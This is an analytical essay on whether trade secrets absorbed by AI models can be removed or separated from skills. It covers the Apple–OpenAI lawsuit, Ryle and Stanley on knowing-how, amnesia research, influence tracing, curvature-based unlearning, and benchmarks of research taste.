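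On 31 August, Apple told the court that Liu, an electrical engineer who had joined OpenAI in January, had used a confidential Apple circuit schematic in his new job. CNA reported Apple's allegation that in March he "trained an AI agent using proprietary Apple information". An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it carry out tasks. 9to5Mac's *Apple reveals ‘shocking evidence’ from ex-employee’s MacBook in OpenAI suit* reports Apple's claim that Liu ran the schematic in LTspice, a circuit simulator, and said in messages from around that time that his agent had learned to run LTspice and review the results. Gizmodo's *Apple Claims Former Employee Stole Trade Secrets for OpenAI* quotes Apple's warning that when an agent or model learns from a trade secret, this "may create irreversible and continually propagating uses of the trade secret".

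OpenAI denies wrongdoing. In *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026), published on 3 August, the company says that it neither has nor wants Apple's trade secrets. It also says that Apple employees had asked Liu for help finding files, and that former staff often keep access because Apple fails to remove it. In the messages OpenAI published, an Apple employee asks Liu, five days after his last day, whether he remembers discussions about a shipping plan. OpenAI chose these messages to support its case, but they still illustrate well why the law makes allowance for memory. Liu still knew things that his old team needed, and he could not have returned that knowledge when he left.

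On 13 October, the judge, Edward Davila, granted part of Apple's request for early evidence. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026) reports that the defendants' expert had found no evidence that Liu used an allegedly secret file with any AI platform. The two sides' experts disagreed about whether anyone had deleted evidence, and Davila did not decide between them. He postponed every request that used the phrase "Apple Originated Information", which he called "amorphous as currently defined", and told Apple to submit a narrower definition.

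A day later OpenAI agreed not to use the disputed secrets while the case continues. The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple* reports that OpenAI made this concession voluntarily, that Davila can enforce it, and that he said at the same hearing he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction. OpenAI must also collect forensic images of 14 employees' devices. About two weeks after the first order, the judge gave Apple access to a personal Mac mini and to records of Liu's activity since 23 January on ChatGPT, Claude, Codex and OpenClaw, according to TecnoAndroid's *Apple contro OpenAI, il giudice autorizza l’esame di un Mac mini*. These records may show what information his agent accessed and kept.

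OpenAI countersued on 27 November, accusing Apple of stealing OpenAI's own hardware secrets through an employee who had returned to Apple. Apple says it has found no evidence of this. According to Mint's *OpenAI vs Apple*, OpenAI also argues that Apple's employment agreements define confidential information so broadly that they could stop people from using skills they gained during their careers. OpenAI is essentially invoking the skill rule. Apple answers that the case is about deliberate theft and "not about inadvertent retention", according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it*. The trial is due to begin on 19 July 2027.

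### Notes or weights?

People say that an agent "learned" something in two quite different situations. In one, the agent saves notes in a file, and its software puts them in front of the model the next time it works. The weights stay the same. In the other, somebody trains the model on the material, which changes the weights. If $x$ is a task, $m$ the notes, $y$ the output and $\theta$ the weights, the two cases are

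$$p_\theta(y \mid x, m) \qquad\text{and}\qquad p_{\theta+\Delta}(y \mid x)$$

where $\Delta$ is the change that training made. Deleting $m$ in the first case leaves $p_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is exactly the model as it was before it saw the schematic. Deleting the schematic in the second case leaves $\Delta$ where it is. The developer could go back to an old copy with weights $\theta$, but would lose everything else the model had learned since. Taking out only the schematic's share of $\Delta$ is a separate technical problem.

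The public accounts of Liu's messages fit the idea that the agent saved notes at least as well as the idea that it was trained. An agent can work out how to run a simulator by trying commands and saving the ones that worked, without any change to its weights. One commenter on Hacker News was "95% sure" that this is what happened, but the commenter was guessing, with no apparent access to the evidence. Knowing how to run LTspice also looks more like general skill than an Apple secret. Apple calls the schematic secret, and it is still unknown whether the agent retained anything from it.

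Apple's word "irreversible" describes changed weights much better than notes. "Continually propagating" could describe either, since one agent can copy its notes to a hundred others. Deleting notes only works if every copy is found, including those in backups and on other devices. Apple says it learned of the schematic's use because the Mac mini had synced with a MacBook. Deletion also doesn't undo any circuit design already improved using the notes, and if a developer later trains a model on the agent's saved sessions, their contents can end up in the weights. The Straits Times' *Apple says OpenAI is destroying evidence in trade secrets case* reports that Apple wants the court to order OpenAI to destroy any proprietary material. OpenAI could probably destroy a folder of notes without losing much, but if the material is in a trained model, it might have to give up the model.

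### What carries over from workers to models

A model doesn't need to earn a living, so if a court forbids its use, the loss falls on a company, which can train another one, though perhaps at great expense. The point about memory doesn't carry over either. An engineer can't leave what she remembers at her old firm, but a company can leave a model behind, return to an earlier version or delete it. Deletion has some precedent. In a 2021 settlement, the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app company Everalbum to destroy models it had built from users' photos without proper consent. Deleting a model protects the information but also destroys the model's competence, and no court could order anything similar for a person.

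Other reasons for the rule apply in part to AI models. A research model gets much of its skill from public text, as an engineer gets much of hers from her education, so a laboratory that also trained the model on its own research record could not fairly claim all of that skill as secret. The public might also benefit if rival developers could use the model's know-how, but the same is true of stolen documents, and courts don't excuse theft for that reason.

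A developer could also test what its model gained from the secrets by comparing it with a model trained only on the public material, though training the second model might cost too much for an ordinary lawsuit. The same test is impossible for an employee like Fowler, because nobody can check what he would have known if he had never worked for Faccenda.

The rule for human workers will still matter to a developer that restricts access to its model. A researcher who plans experiments with the model for three years will probably absorb some of its judgement, including expectations based on failed runs she never saw. If she leaves for a rival, she can argue that this judgement is now her own skill, and on Hrdy's reading of the rule she might well win.

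## Are skills held apart from facts, in people and in language models?

A researcher can pick up a model's judgement without seeing the logs behind it, but the model was trained on those logs. According to step 2 of the argument, this training gave it a tendency to propose fewer experiments on order, which may or may not be separate from the facts in the logs. If the model looks up a stored fact whenever it plans an experiment, deleting the fact also deletes the tendency. If the two are separate, a developer could delete the facts and keep the tendency, but the tendency might still reveal what the laboratory learned.

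### Is knowing how a kind of knowing facts?

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle attacked the idea that people act intelligently by first considering a truth and then applying it. He argued that people can also consider truths well or badly. A chess player, for example, may recall a maxim that doesn't fit the position. If every intelligent act required an earlier intelligent act of thinking, that thinking would require another before it, and so on without end. It would then be "a logical impossibility for anyone ever to break into the circle" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*). Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something is an ability made up of dispositions and can't be a matter of knowing facts. Step 2 describes what a model gets from the research record in the same way.

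Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, defended the view that Ryle rejected. They argued that his regress needs two premises: that people contemplate a proposition whenever they act, and that contemplating a proposition is itself an action. The first premise is plausible only for intentional actions, since people digest food without contemplating a proposition first. But when someone opens a door, any thought about how doors work usually comes without her intending it, so it needs no further thought behind it. According to Thornton's course notes on the paper, no consistent reading of both premises can sustain a regress. Noë (2005), in *Against Intellectualism*, finds this reply unsatisfactory. He doesn't defend Ryle's version of the argument, but he thinks a similar one succeeds. *Problems with Intellectualism* argues against Stanley's later claim that automatic mechanisms end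 the regress.

Stanley and Williamson base their own view on grammar. Someone who knows when to swing a racket knows the answer to a question, and the answer is a fact. Stanley and Krakauer (2013), in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, say the same of knowing how to swing it. They add that people can know such a fact without being able to put it into words. Their example is a punch-drunk boxer who can't describe how he fights a left-hander but can swing his fists and say "this is how".

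If Stanley and Williamson are right, a model that has read the laboratory's findings and now acts on them holds facts, but a person may only be able to point to some of those facts ("this is how the laboratory picks its next run"). Such facts would not be declarative knowledge, which people can state, and a security officer couldn't list them. The weak form could therefore be true even if every skill consists of facts.

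Suppose instead that Ryle is right. Then the model needs an ability to apply what it read, which no stored statement can supply. But a model trained only on public text may already have this ability. If a user gives such a model a note saying that order rarely matters, it will usually take the note into account when it plans. Ryle's argument doesn't show that the ability came from the research record, so it doesn't support step 3.

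### Learning without remembering

Psychologists have studied people who learn a skill but forget the lessons. In 1953 surgeons operated on both temporal lobes of H.M., a patient with severe epilepsy, and afterwards he could not form lasting memories of most events. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace the outline of a star that he could see only in a mirror. Stanley and Krakauer report that he improved over three days, although each day he had no memory of the task. Milner, Corkin and Teuber (1968) found that he could also retain very simple mazes, provided the sequence of turns fit within his immediate memory span, but he learned them extremely slowly.

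Mirror drawing depends largely on hand and eye, but Cohen and Squire (1980) tested a skill that involves words. *Procedural Learning and Memory Rehabilitation in Korsakoff's Syndrome* (Oudman, Nijboer and colleagues, 2015) describes the experiment. Eight amnesic patients and six healthy people read aloud from cards that showed three nouns in mirror writing. Four of the patients had Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder caused by a lack of thiamine, usually after years of heavy drinking. The participants practised on three consecutive days and read another block of cards 13 weeks later. Half of the cards were repeated and the rest were new.

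This design separates two kinds of learning. Someone who gets faster on new cards has learned to read mirror writing, while any extra speed on the repeated cards comes from having seen those words before. The patients acquired the skill at about the same rate as the healthy group and still had it after three months, but they gained less from the repetition and had trouble recognising words they had already read.

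Another patient with Korsakoff's syndrome spent seven sessions learning a procedure for squaring two-digit numbers. (One such procedure turns 47² into 50 × 44 + 9.) According to Oudman and colleagues, he could apply it at the same rate as healthy people but couldn't state it when asked or handle exceptions to it. A model in his position would avoid experiments on order without being able to report that the laboratory had run any. An auditor who questioned it about the laboratory's findings would have nothing to list. The model might also go wrong in the exceptional cases where order does matter.

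Stanley and Krakauer object that these patients relied on facts more than the usual account suggests. H.M. heard the instructions afresh each day and used them while he worked. In a later study by Roy and Park, amnesic patients got better at handling unfamiliar tools only when someone explained the tools again each day. Stanley and Krakauer conclude that the patients kept only the precision of their movements, whereas a real skill also requires knowing what to do. Even H.M.'s improvement is hard to explain, because unconscious adaptation hinders people in mirror-reversed tasks even after a few days of practice, according to *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training*.

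Amnesic patients also do worse when a task demands more planning. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. One patient with Korsakoff's syndrome learned the three-disc version, which takes at least 7 moves, as fast as healthy people did. But in another team's study, which used five discs and so required at least 31 moves, amnesic patients improved less than healthy people did. Planning research is surely more like the harder puzzle than like mirror reading, so the human evidence is weakest for the kind of skill a developer would want. The samples were also small, and some studies had only one patient.

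Another difference between these patients and a trained model is that H.M. never stored the facts, whereas a developer cleaning up a finished model has to remove facts that are already there. His case is closer to that of a model whose developer filtered the facts out before training. Brains also seem to use different regions for learning facts and learning skills, but nobody designs a language model with separate weights for each.

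### From stated rules to habits

*Acquisition of Cognitive Skill* (Anderson, 1981) offers a theory of how facts turn into skills. A learner starts with facts about the task and works out what to do by interpreting them, often while repeating them to herself. With practice she stops consulting the facts, because she has built rules of the form "if this is the goal and that is the situation, do this". Anderson calls this change *knowledge compilation*. He estimates that reasonable proficiency in any significant cognitive skill takes at least a hundred hours of learning and practice.

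A newcomer to the invented laboratory might start with one fact, the success rate of each kind of change, and two general rules, one for recalling these rates and one for picking the kind of change with the highest rate. Compilation merges the two rules into one, which Anderson calls composition. It also builds the fact into the merged rule so that she no longer needs to recall it, which he calls proceduralization. She ends up with a rule like "to improve the mix, vary the share of code", which does not include the success rates themselves.

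Forgetting the original fact would not erase the new rule. If training compiles findings in a similar way, deleting a finding from the model would leave the habit in place. A habit can also outlast its usefulness, as in the Einstellung effect that Anderson discusses, where people keep using a practised method on problems that have an easier solution. A model might likewise keep varying the share of code long after that stopped helping.

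However, Anderson's theory does not rule out listing the rules that make up a compiled skill. He writes out 12 rules for column addition, and anyone could delete one of them. His system also handles exceptions, because a specific rule takes precedence over a general one, just as English speakers say "men" instead of adding an "s" to "man". A laboratory's lesson that order matters only under certain conditions could be one of these specific rules. A language model's habits are hard to list because they are stored in its weights, rather than in a table of rules that a censor could edit line by line. Its facts are hard to list for the same reason.

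A language model also doesn't have to start from stated facts, since training on each log changes its weights directly. Training might resemble compilation more closely if the model first reasoned in writing from a finding it had read, and the developer then trained it on its own successful answers with the reasoning removed. The model would learn to make the same choices without mentioning the finding.

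### Tracing answers to documents

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimated which training documents made particular answers more likely in two Cohere models, one with 7 billion weights and one with 35 billion. They asked each model 40 factual questions, such as how tall the highest mountain is, and 40 questions that required simple mathematics. The smaller model did two-step arithmetic, the larger one solved linear equations, and both calculated the slope of a line through two points. The researchers chose types of problem that the model got right at least 80% of the time.

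The direct way to measure a document's influence is to remove it, train the model again and see how the probability of the answer changes. Nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents, so Ruis and colleagues used an approximation. In slightly simplified form it is

$$I(x) \approx \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(a \mid q)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)$$

where $x$ is the document, $q$ the question and $a$ the model's answer, including its working. The last factor is the direction in which training on the document pushes the weights, and the first is the direction that would make the answer more probable. The score is high when the two directions agree. The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the training error curves around the current weights, and its inverse reduces the score in directions where other training data would resist the change.

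Ranking all the training data for a single question would take roughly as much computation as the original training. So the researchers scored a sample of 5 million documents, about 2.5 billion tokens (pieces of text), from the general text that Cohere had first trained the models on.

Ruis and colleagues found that a document that helped a model with one slope problem tended to help it with other slope problems that used different numbers. They saw this kind of pattern in three of the four combinations of model and problem type. For factual questions, they mostly found no such correlation, so the models drew largely on different documents for each fact. Control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but required no reasoning also mostly showed no correlation. Some of the overlap among the mathematical problems seems to come from the way the models format their steps.

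The researchers then searched the 500 most influential documents for each question, with help from a larger model. They found the answer for 55% of the factual questions put to the smaller model and 30% of those put to the larger one. For the mathematical questions, they found it only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger. A lack of answers in the sample doesn't fully explain this, because for 13 of the 20 two-step sums they found answers to individual steps in documents outside the top 500.

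The influential documents for slope problems often showed how to calculate a slope, in formulas or code. Such a document appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. This fits the invented laboratory, where a few files state the best ratio but the lesson about order is spread over hundreds of logs.

But the mathematics in this study differs from a research secret. The rule for a slope, $(y_2 - y_1)/(x_2 - x_1)$, fits on one line, so a security officer could list it as easily as any fact. It is also common in public text, whereas a laboratory might describe a secret method in only a dozen files. So finding that a model learned a procedure from many documents doesn't rule out that someone could state the procedure or find its sources.

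Ruis and colleagues describe their results as evidence rather than proof. They can't rule out that the models relied on rare documents outside the sample, though they think this unlikely for such simple mathematics. Their estimate treats attention, the part of the network that moves information between words, as fixed, and it ignores the later training that taught the models to follow instructions. They were also surprised that, for the larger model, the top-ranked documents accounted for a bigger share of the total influence on mathematical answers than on factual ones. As an explanation, they suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times before it memorises it.

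### Removing what a model has memorised

A model can learn a fact and a skill from different documents and still store both in the same weights, so tracing sources can't settle whether facts and skills are separate inside the model. Researchers at the company Goodfire tested this more directly in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025). They deleted part of the weights of OLMo-2 7B, a language model with publicly available training data, and measured what it could still do.

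They chose what to delete by its effect on the model's average error. If somebody moves the weights of a fully trained model a small distance $\delta$ in the direction $v$, the error rises by roughly

$$\Delta L \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^2\, v^{\top} H v$$

When many different texts depend on a direction, this change makes the model worse at predicting all of them, and the average error rises steeply. The model may become unable to reproduce a memorised passage that alone depends on the direction, but the average over millions of texts hardly changes. Directions where the average error is nearly flat are therefore a good place to look for memorised text.

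Merullo and colleagues estimated the curvature from about 20 million tokens. In three of the model's later layers, they kept the steepest components, which together accounted for 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the rest. They didn't need a list of what the model should forget, although they used some known passages to choose the layers.

The edit cut the share of memorised training passages in a test set that the model could complete word for word from 99.9% to 3.4%. For well-known historical quotations, the share fell to 16.1%, compared with 60% under a competing method that learns from examples of what to forget. The model also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, as its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 19.0 to 22.8. The table shows the share of its original performance that the model kept on each kind of task.

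| Task | Share of original performance left |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts without a text | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

Reasoning and recitation evidently depend largely on different parts of the weights. But the edit removed passages much better than it removed knowledge, and most of the model's facts survived. Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% of its original level for naming a company's chief executive, but barely changed for naming a country's largest city. A laboratory's best ratio is certainly rarer in a model's training data than the largest city in France, so it might be easier to remove, unless hundreds of configuration files repeat it.

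Arithmetic doesn't fit a simple division between facts and skills, because it is a procedure, yet the edit damaged it more than factual recall. In one example, the edited model correctly worked out that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, in the same words as the original model, but then gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Ruis and colleagues found that two-step sums draw on documents about similar calculations. A skill learned from many documents can apparently still depend on narrow and fragile parts of the weights, though the two teams studied different models.

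Merullo and colleagues say they can only speculate about the cause. The deleted components may have held memorised sums or a precise mechanism for calculating. Either way, the edit seems to separate what the model uses widely from what it uses rarely, which only roughly matches the difference between skills and facts. The researchers also don't claim to have removed any memory permanently, since memorised text tends to resurface after further training.

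They also applied the method to an image classifier. They had trained it with random labels on 10% of its images, and it could learn those labels only by memorising them. After the edit, it gave the random label for 3.5% of these images, down from 81.6%, and the true label for 66.5%, up from 10.5%. The classifier had evidently learned enough from the other images to label most of these correctly without the memorised answers.

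### When the secret is a procedure

The image experiment raises a security concern. Its memorised labels were mostly wrong, but a laboratory's secrets are presumably right, so a skill that survives the edit could lead somebody back to them. For example, a model that has lost the best ratio but still varies the share of code first would help a rival find a good ratio in far fewer runs.

The partial separation of facts from skills therefore affects the two forms of the argument differently. If the laboratory only wants to hide the ratio and similar findings, and can remove them from the model while keeping its ability to plan experiments, the strong form is false for secrets of that kind. If the laboratory wants to hide its habit of trying the code share first, removing every stated success rate might leave the habit untouched. That would support the weak form, because a censor could work through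 a complete list of facts and still miss the secret.

Merullo and colleagues' results suggest that whether a habit survives the edit may depend on how widely the model uses it. Checking for overlap with the test set is useful in nearly every experiment, so that habit would probably survive, as logical reasoning did, but it is hardly a secret. A lesson about the few conditions under which order matters is useful far less often, so the edit might damage it, as it damaged arithmetic and rare facts. But narrow lessons like this are probably the ones rivals lack. If much of the laboratory's advantage lies in them, the edit would protect the secrets by destroying the competence, as the strong form predicts.

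Neither Ruis and colleagues nor Merullo and colleagues tested research judgement. Cohen and Squire's test with cards suggests how to do so. Experimenters could train a model on a research record, edit its weights, and ask it to predict the results of experiments from the record and of new experiments of the same kinds. If the edited model could no longer recall the recorded results but still predicted the new ones better than a public model does, it would have kept a skill without the facts. A rival with access to the model could also use those predictions.

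## Can research judgement be learned from a record of past research?

Step 2 of the argument is that a model trained on a research record learns expectations and habits as well as facts. No developer seems to have published a test of this on its own private record. But several teams have trained models on public records, such as which journals articles appeared in, how often other papers cited them, and which methods did best on benchmarks. They tested how well the models judged research that wasn't in the training data.

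A model trained on one field's record has probably learned something general about research if it also judges work from other fields and later years well. If it doesn't, it has probably learned lessons specific to that record. This is only a rule of thumb, because a model can also fail elsewhere when the text is unfamiliar, and a lesson that applies everywhere can still be secret.

### Journals and citations

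Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, used the record of which journals accepted which articles. They reduced each article to a short pitch containing only its research question and theoretical framing. A model had to place each pitch in one of four tiers of journal prestige, so random guessing would score 25%. For each of eight fields, the researchers fine-tuned (further trained) small models on about 2,100 to 5,600 pitches, each paired with its tier. The test articles all came out after June 2025.

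The accuracy of the best model for each field ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. In management, a model with 4 billion weights reached 59.2%. A majority vote of journal editors and editorial board members, excluding ties, reached 41.6%, and 11 leading general models averaged 31.1%. Individual editors hardly agreed on the tiers, yet the field's decisions over the years evidently contain a pattern. Gong and colleagues describe this as what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge, which a model can now extract from records.

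But a journal's prestige isn't the same as an article's quality, and a model could score well by learning which topics and phrases prestigious journals favour. Gong and colleagues reply that untrained models would then have scored well too, but they scored near chance. This reply is weak, because training may be what teaches a model to use such cues. Another of their tests suggests a more modest gain. When GPT-4.1 only had to pick the better of two pitches, training on management articles raised its accuracy from 76.0% to 84.3%. The untrained model could already rank pitches fairly well, so a good part of what it lacked was presumably knowledge of where the field sets the boundaries between tiers.

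Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citations instead. They built 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, with one paper in each pair cited far more than the other. They used reinforcement learning to train models to reason in writing and then name the more cited paper, rewarding only correct answers. In the tests, a model had to pick the right paper in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would score 25%. Training raised a 30-billion-weight model's score from 69.7% to 82.7%, about level with GPT-5.4's 81.6%.

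The same researchers also trained a second model to propose follow-up studies to recent papers, using a trained judge to score its ideas. A panel of three language models preferred its ideas to those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time. But the figure was 73.0% when an untrained judge scored the ideas during training, so the citation record accounts for only a small part of the improvement. Nobody carried out the proposed studies, so it is unknown whether the ideas would have worked.

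### Predicting which idea will work

Benchmark results are closer to what an AI laboratory logs, because they show whether an idea worked, not just whether people liked it. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave models a research goal and two ideas, and asked which idea would do better on a set of benchmarks. Leading models of the time did no better than guessing, even when they could search for relevant papers. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on past ideas raised its accuracy on later ones from about 51% to 77%. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo gained little from such training, which suggests a model must already know a fair amount about the subject before a record helps.

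In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) got a similar result with much smaller models. They took 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards in natural language processing (NLP) and removed results and names from the descriptions. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, to pick the winner of each pair. The fine-tuned model was right on 77.1% of the test pairs, again counting only answers that were correct with the ideas in both orders. GPT-5 reached 61.1% without special training, and the original Qwen3-8B did no better than chance.

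In this study, the model that gave only an answer did better than the versions that also gave reasons, whose accuracy reached at most 73%. One of those versions stopped writing reasons partway through training. When the researchers penalised short answers, it repeated the same few sentences before naming a winner, but was still right 72.7% of the time. Gong and colleagues likewise found that a model trained to reason about management pitches scored 40.3%, well below the models trained to give only the tier. Wen and colleagues found that reasoning written by their model didn't help.

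These results partly support the weak form, because asking such a model for its reasons wouldn't help an auditor list its secrets. Tong and colleagues' judges are a partial counterexample, since they reasoned in writing and did well. But nobody has shown that the written reasons determine the judges' answers.

### How far does the judgement carry?

The next table shows how well some of these models did in the field they were trained on and in other fields. Random guessing would score 25% in every row, though an untrained model can score lower if it tends to pick whichever idea comes first.

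| Training record | Model | Same field | Other fields | Untrained model on the other fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management journals | GPT-4.1 | 55.0% | 37.9% (seven social sciences) | Near chance |
| Computer science citations | Qwen3-4B | 75.4% | 60.6% (physics) | 51.8% |
| NLP leaderboards | Qwen3-8B | 77.1% | 45.7% (benchmarks outside NLP) | 12.6% at best |

All three models kept only part of their advantage. The leaderboard model lost much of its advantage and did no better than GPT-5 (46.0%) outside NLP, although a version trained to reason reached 49.1%.

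Tong and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how much carries over, because they also trained the same models on all fields together. For Qwen3-4B, the share of the improvement in physics that came from computer science papers alone is

$$\frac{60.6 - 51.8}{74.1 - 51.8} \approx 0.39$$

where 74.1% is its score in physics after training on all fields. The remaining three-fifths needed papers from physics or other fields, or perhaps just more training data. The ratio is also 0.39 for the 30-billion-weight model. But for an older 32-billion-weight model it is 0.98, so almost the whole gain carried over. Some of that gain may have come from learning to give the same answer in both orders, which isn't a lesson about any field.

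The learned judgement lasted fairly well. Tong and colleagues trained on papers up to 2024, and their larger judge was as accurate on papers from 2025 (83.1%) as on earlier ones. It also got better at predicting which of two conference submissions reviewers had scored higher. In management, a model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on the recent test, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on newer articles. The version trained on older articles called pitches "exceptional" about 50% too often, because journals have become harder to get into. A research laboratory's standards probably change much faster than those of journals.

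Changes in format affected small models most. When Gong and colleagues shortened the pitches to brief statements of the idea, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, but the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. The field was still management, so a small model's failure in another field may partly reflect unfamiliar wording. Mule and colleagues' best model for this purpose scored 67.5% on the test set that Wen and colleagues had built differently. The fairer comparison for that score is the 77% that GPT-4.1 reached after Wen and colleagues trained it on their own record, rather than the 51.4% of an untrained GPT-4.1, which Mule and colleagues use.

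So training on a record can give a model judgement it didn't have before, and some of that judgement is specific to the record. This is good evidence that step 2 is possible. However, these models learned from short descriptions with known answers. A laboratory's logs are far messier, and choosing between two finished ideas is much easier than deciding what to try next.

### Measuring taste by computing time

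*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark P-Zero Research released in October, tests whether models can choose what to try next. It measures how well a model designs a series of experiments and learns from the results. Its eight unpublished tasks include choosing training data and training a small language model.

To separate research taste from programming skill, the benchmark splits the work between two agents. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes experiments in words and interprets the results. The Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports back. Each attempt can use the chip for up to 40 hours.

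Jaffe and Sherburn also hired 24 human experts, who had recently worked at places like OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts used the same Coder and had the same 40 hours. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became its baseline.

The main score is the *compute multiplier*:

$$m = \frac{\text{computing time the expert needed to reach score } s}{\text{computing time the model needed to reach score } s}$$

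Here $s$ is the final score of whichever of the two did worse, and that side's time counts as the full 40 hours. Suppose the expert finishes with a score of 70 and the model first reaches 70 after 20 hours. Then $m = 40/20 = 2$, so the model used its experiments twice as efficiently. Suppose that on another task the model finishes at 50, which the expert had reached after 10 hours. Then $m = 10/40 = 0.25$. The benchmark combines tasks with a geometric mean, which here gives $\sqrt{2 \times 0.25} \approx 0.71$, so this model would be somewhat worse than the experts overall. (For models far from human level, Jaffe and Sherburn convert the scores through other reference models.)

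The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The interval is wide because there are only eight tasks and the multiplier often differs enormously between them. GPT-4 scored 0.03. The multiplier of leading models has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout.

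Jaffe and Sherburn also tested something close to what this report calls a prior. They took 1,173 experiments from the attempts on four tasks and asked models to predict each one's score from its description and the scores of earlier experiments in the same attempt. They measured the error relative to how much scores had been changing from one experiment to the next. Repeating the last score gave an error of 0.608, and random variation in training and scoring means the error can't go below about 0.211. The models have closed about half of the gap between these two figures. If the trend continues, they will have closed 90% of it by October 2030.

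None of the experiments was very original. A language model sorted 540 of the models' final submissions into four classes: standard recipes, combinations of published parts, modified versions of published parts, and inventions with a part that doesn't exist in the literature. It found no inventions among them, or among about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful attempts, including experiments that failed. The human experts' submissions contained no inventions either, which weakens this as evidence against the models. The tasks may not call for inventions in 40 hours.

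The models also had a weakness in how they handled random variation. The strongest experts measured early on how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it could easily mistake luck for progress. Measuring this variation early is the sort of habit a model might pick up from a good laboratory's logs.

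Jaffe and Sherburn say their tasks may overstate the models' ability, since the tasks are easy to check, need only one chip and come with a clear measure of progress. When they withheld that measure on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop isn't statistically significant. The benchmark also doesn't test whether models can choose problems worth solving. On the other hand, a run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average and an expert's run cost $9,123, so the models might do better with an equal budget.

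### Choosing before the results are in

In TasteVal, a model gets a score after nearly every experiment and can correct itself. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested judgement without this feedback. Six models read seven recent NLP papers and proposed five small experiments for each, working either alone or as a team of copies. They predicted whether each experiment would pass a threshold they had set, and ranked the five from most to least worthwhile. Other agents then tried to carry out all 415 experiments, including the lowest-ranked, and three language models judged the results.

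The judges considered 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new, and 73 of these also went beyond the original paper in a way that wasn't obvious. The models were worse at choosing among their own proposals. Their top choice matched the judges' favourite more often than a random pick would, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than the experiment the model had written first. Models may already write their best idea first, in which case ranking them would add little. The models' predictions were better than a simple base rate, but not measurably better than those of a fresh copy of the model that had seen only the paper and the five proposals.

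This doesn't contradict TasteVal, because a model can be good at improving a solution step by step and still be mediocre at picking a direction in advance. Picking a direction is closer to what the argument calls research taste, and seven papers are too few to measure that skill precisely.

In another benchmark, *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models to score 300 published papers in six disciplines and compared the answers with scores from a formula. Citations make up 29.5% of the formula and the journal's prestige another 15.3%. One physics paper from 1998 has a correct score of 46.36 out of 100, and 24 of those points come from its citations and its journal. Models generally did better when they could look papers up in bibliographic databases, as one would expect if the benchmark tests whether they know a paper's reputation.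 The results are therefore weak evidence of how well a model can judge an experiment that nobody has run.

None of the three benchmarks can show where a model's taste came from. TasteVal's tasks are new to every developer, so knowing what works with its own developer's data and code doesn't raise a model's score. Opus 5.5 may have learned to plan experiments from public papers, reinforcement learning on unrelated tasks, Anthropic's own research record, or all of these. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that developers may not yet be training for experimental taste directly, in which case much of the progress would be a by-product of general improvement.

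### The missing experiment

An experiment with two copies of one model could settle the question. A laboratory would train one copy on its private research record and the other on an equal amount of public research material, so that any difference between them came from the content of the record and not the amount of training. Both copies would then plan experiments for problems in the same laboratory that were newer than the record, so that remembering an old result couldn't help. They would also work on problems from elsewhere.

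In the report's notation, with $C_k$ for competence on problems of kind $k$, the record's contribution is

$$G_k = C_k(P+R) - C_k(P)$$

where $P$ now includes the extra public material. If $G_k$ is about zero everywhere, training on the record has taught the model nothing useful and step 2 fails. A gain in every field, including unrelated ones, would point to general skill. If the gain appears only in the laboratory's own work, the model has learned lessons about that laboratory's particular data and code, which a rival could hardly use.

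The argument therefore holds only if the model also improves on a rival laboratory's problems of the same kind. A test that only compares the laboratory's own problems with all others would miss this improvement, so the outside problems should include work by close competitors as well as research in distant fields.

Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. Only a developer with a large private record of research could run it properly, and that developer might well treat the result as a secret too.

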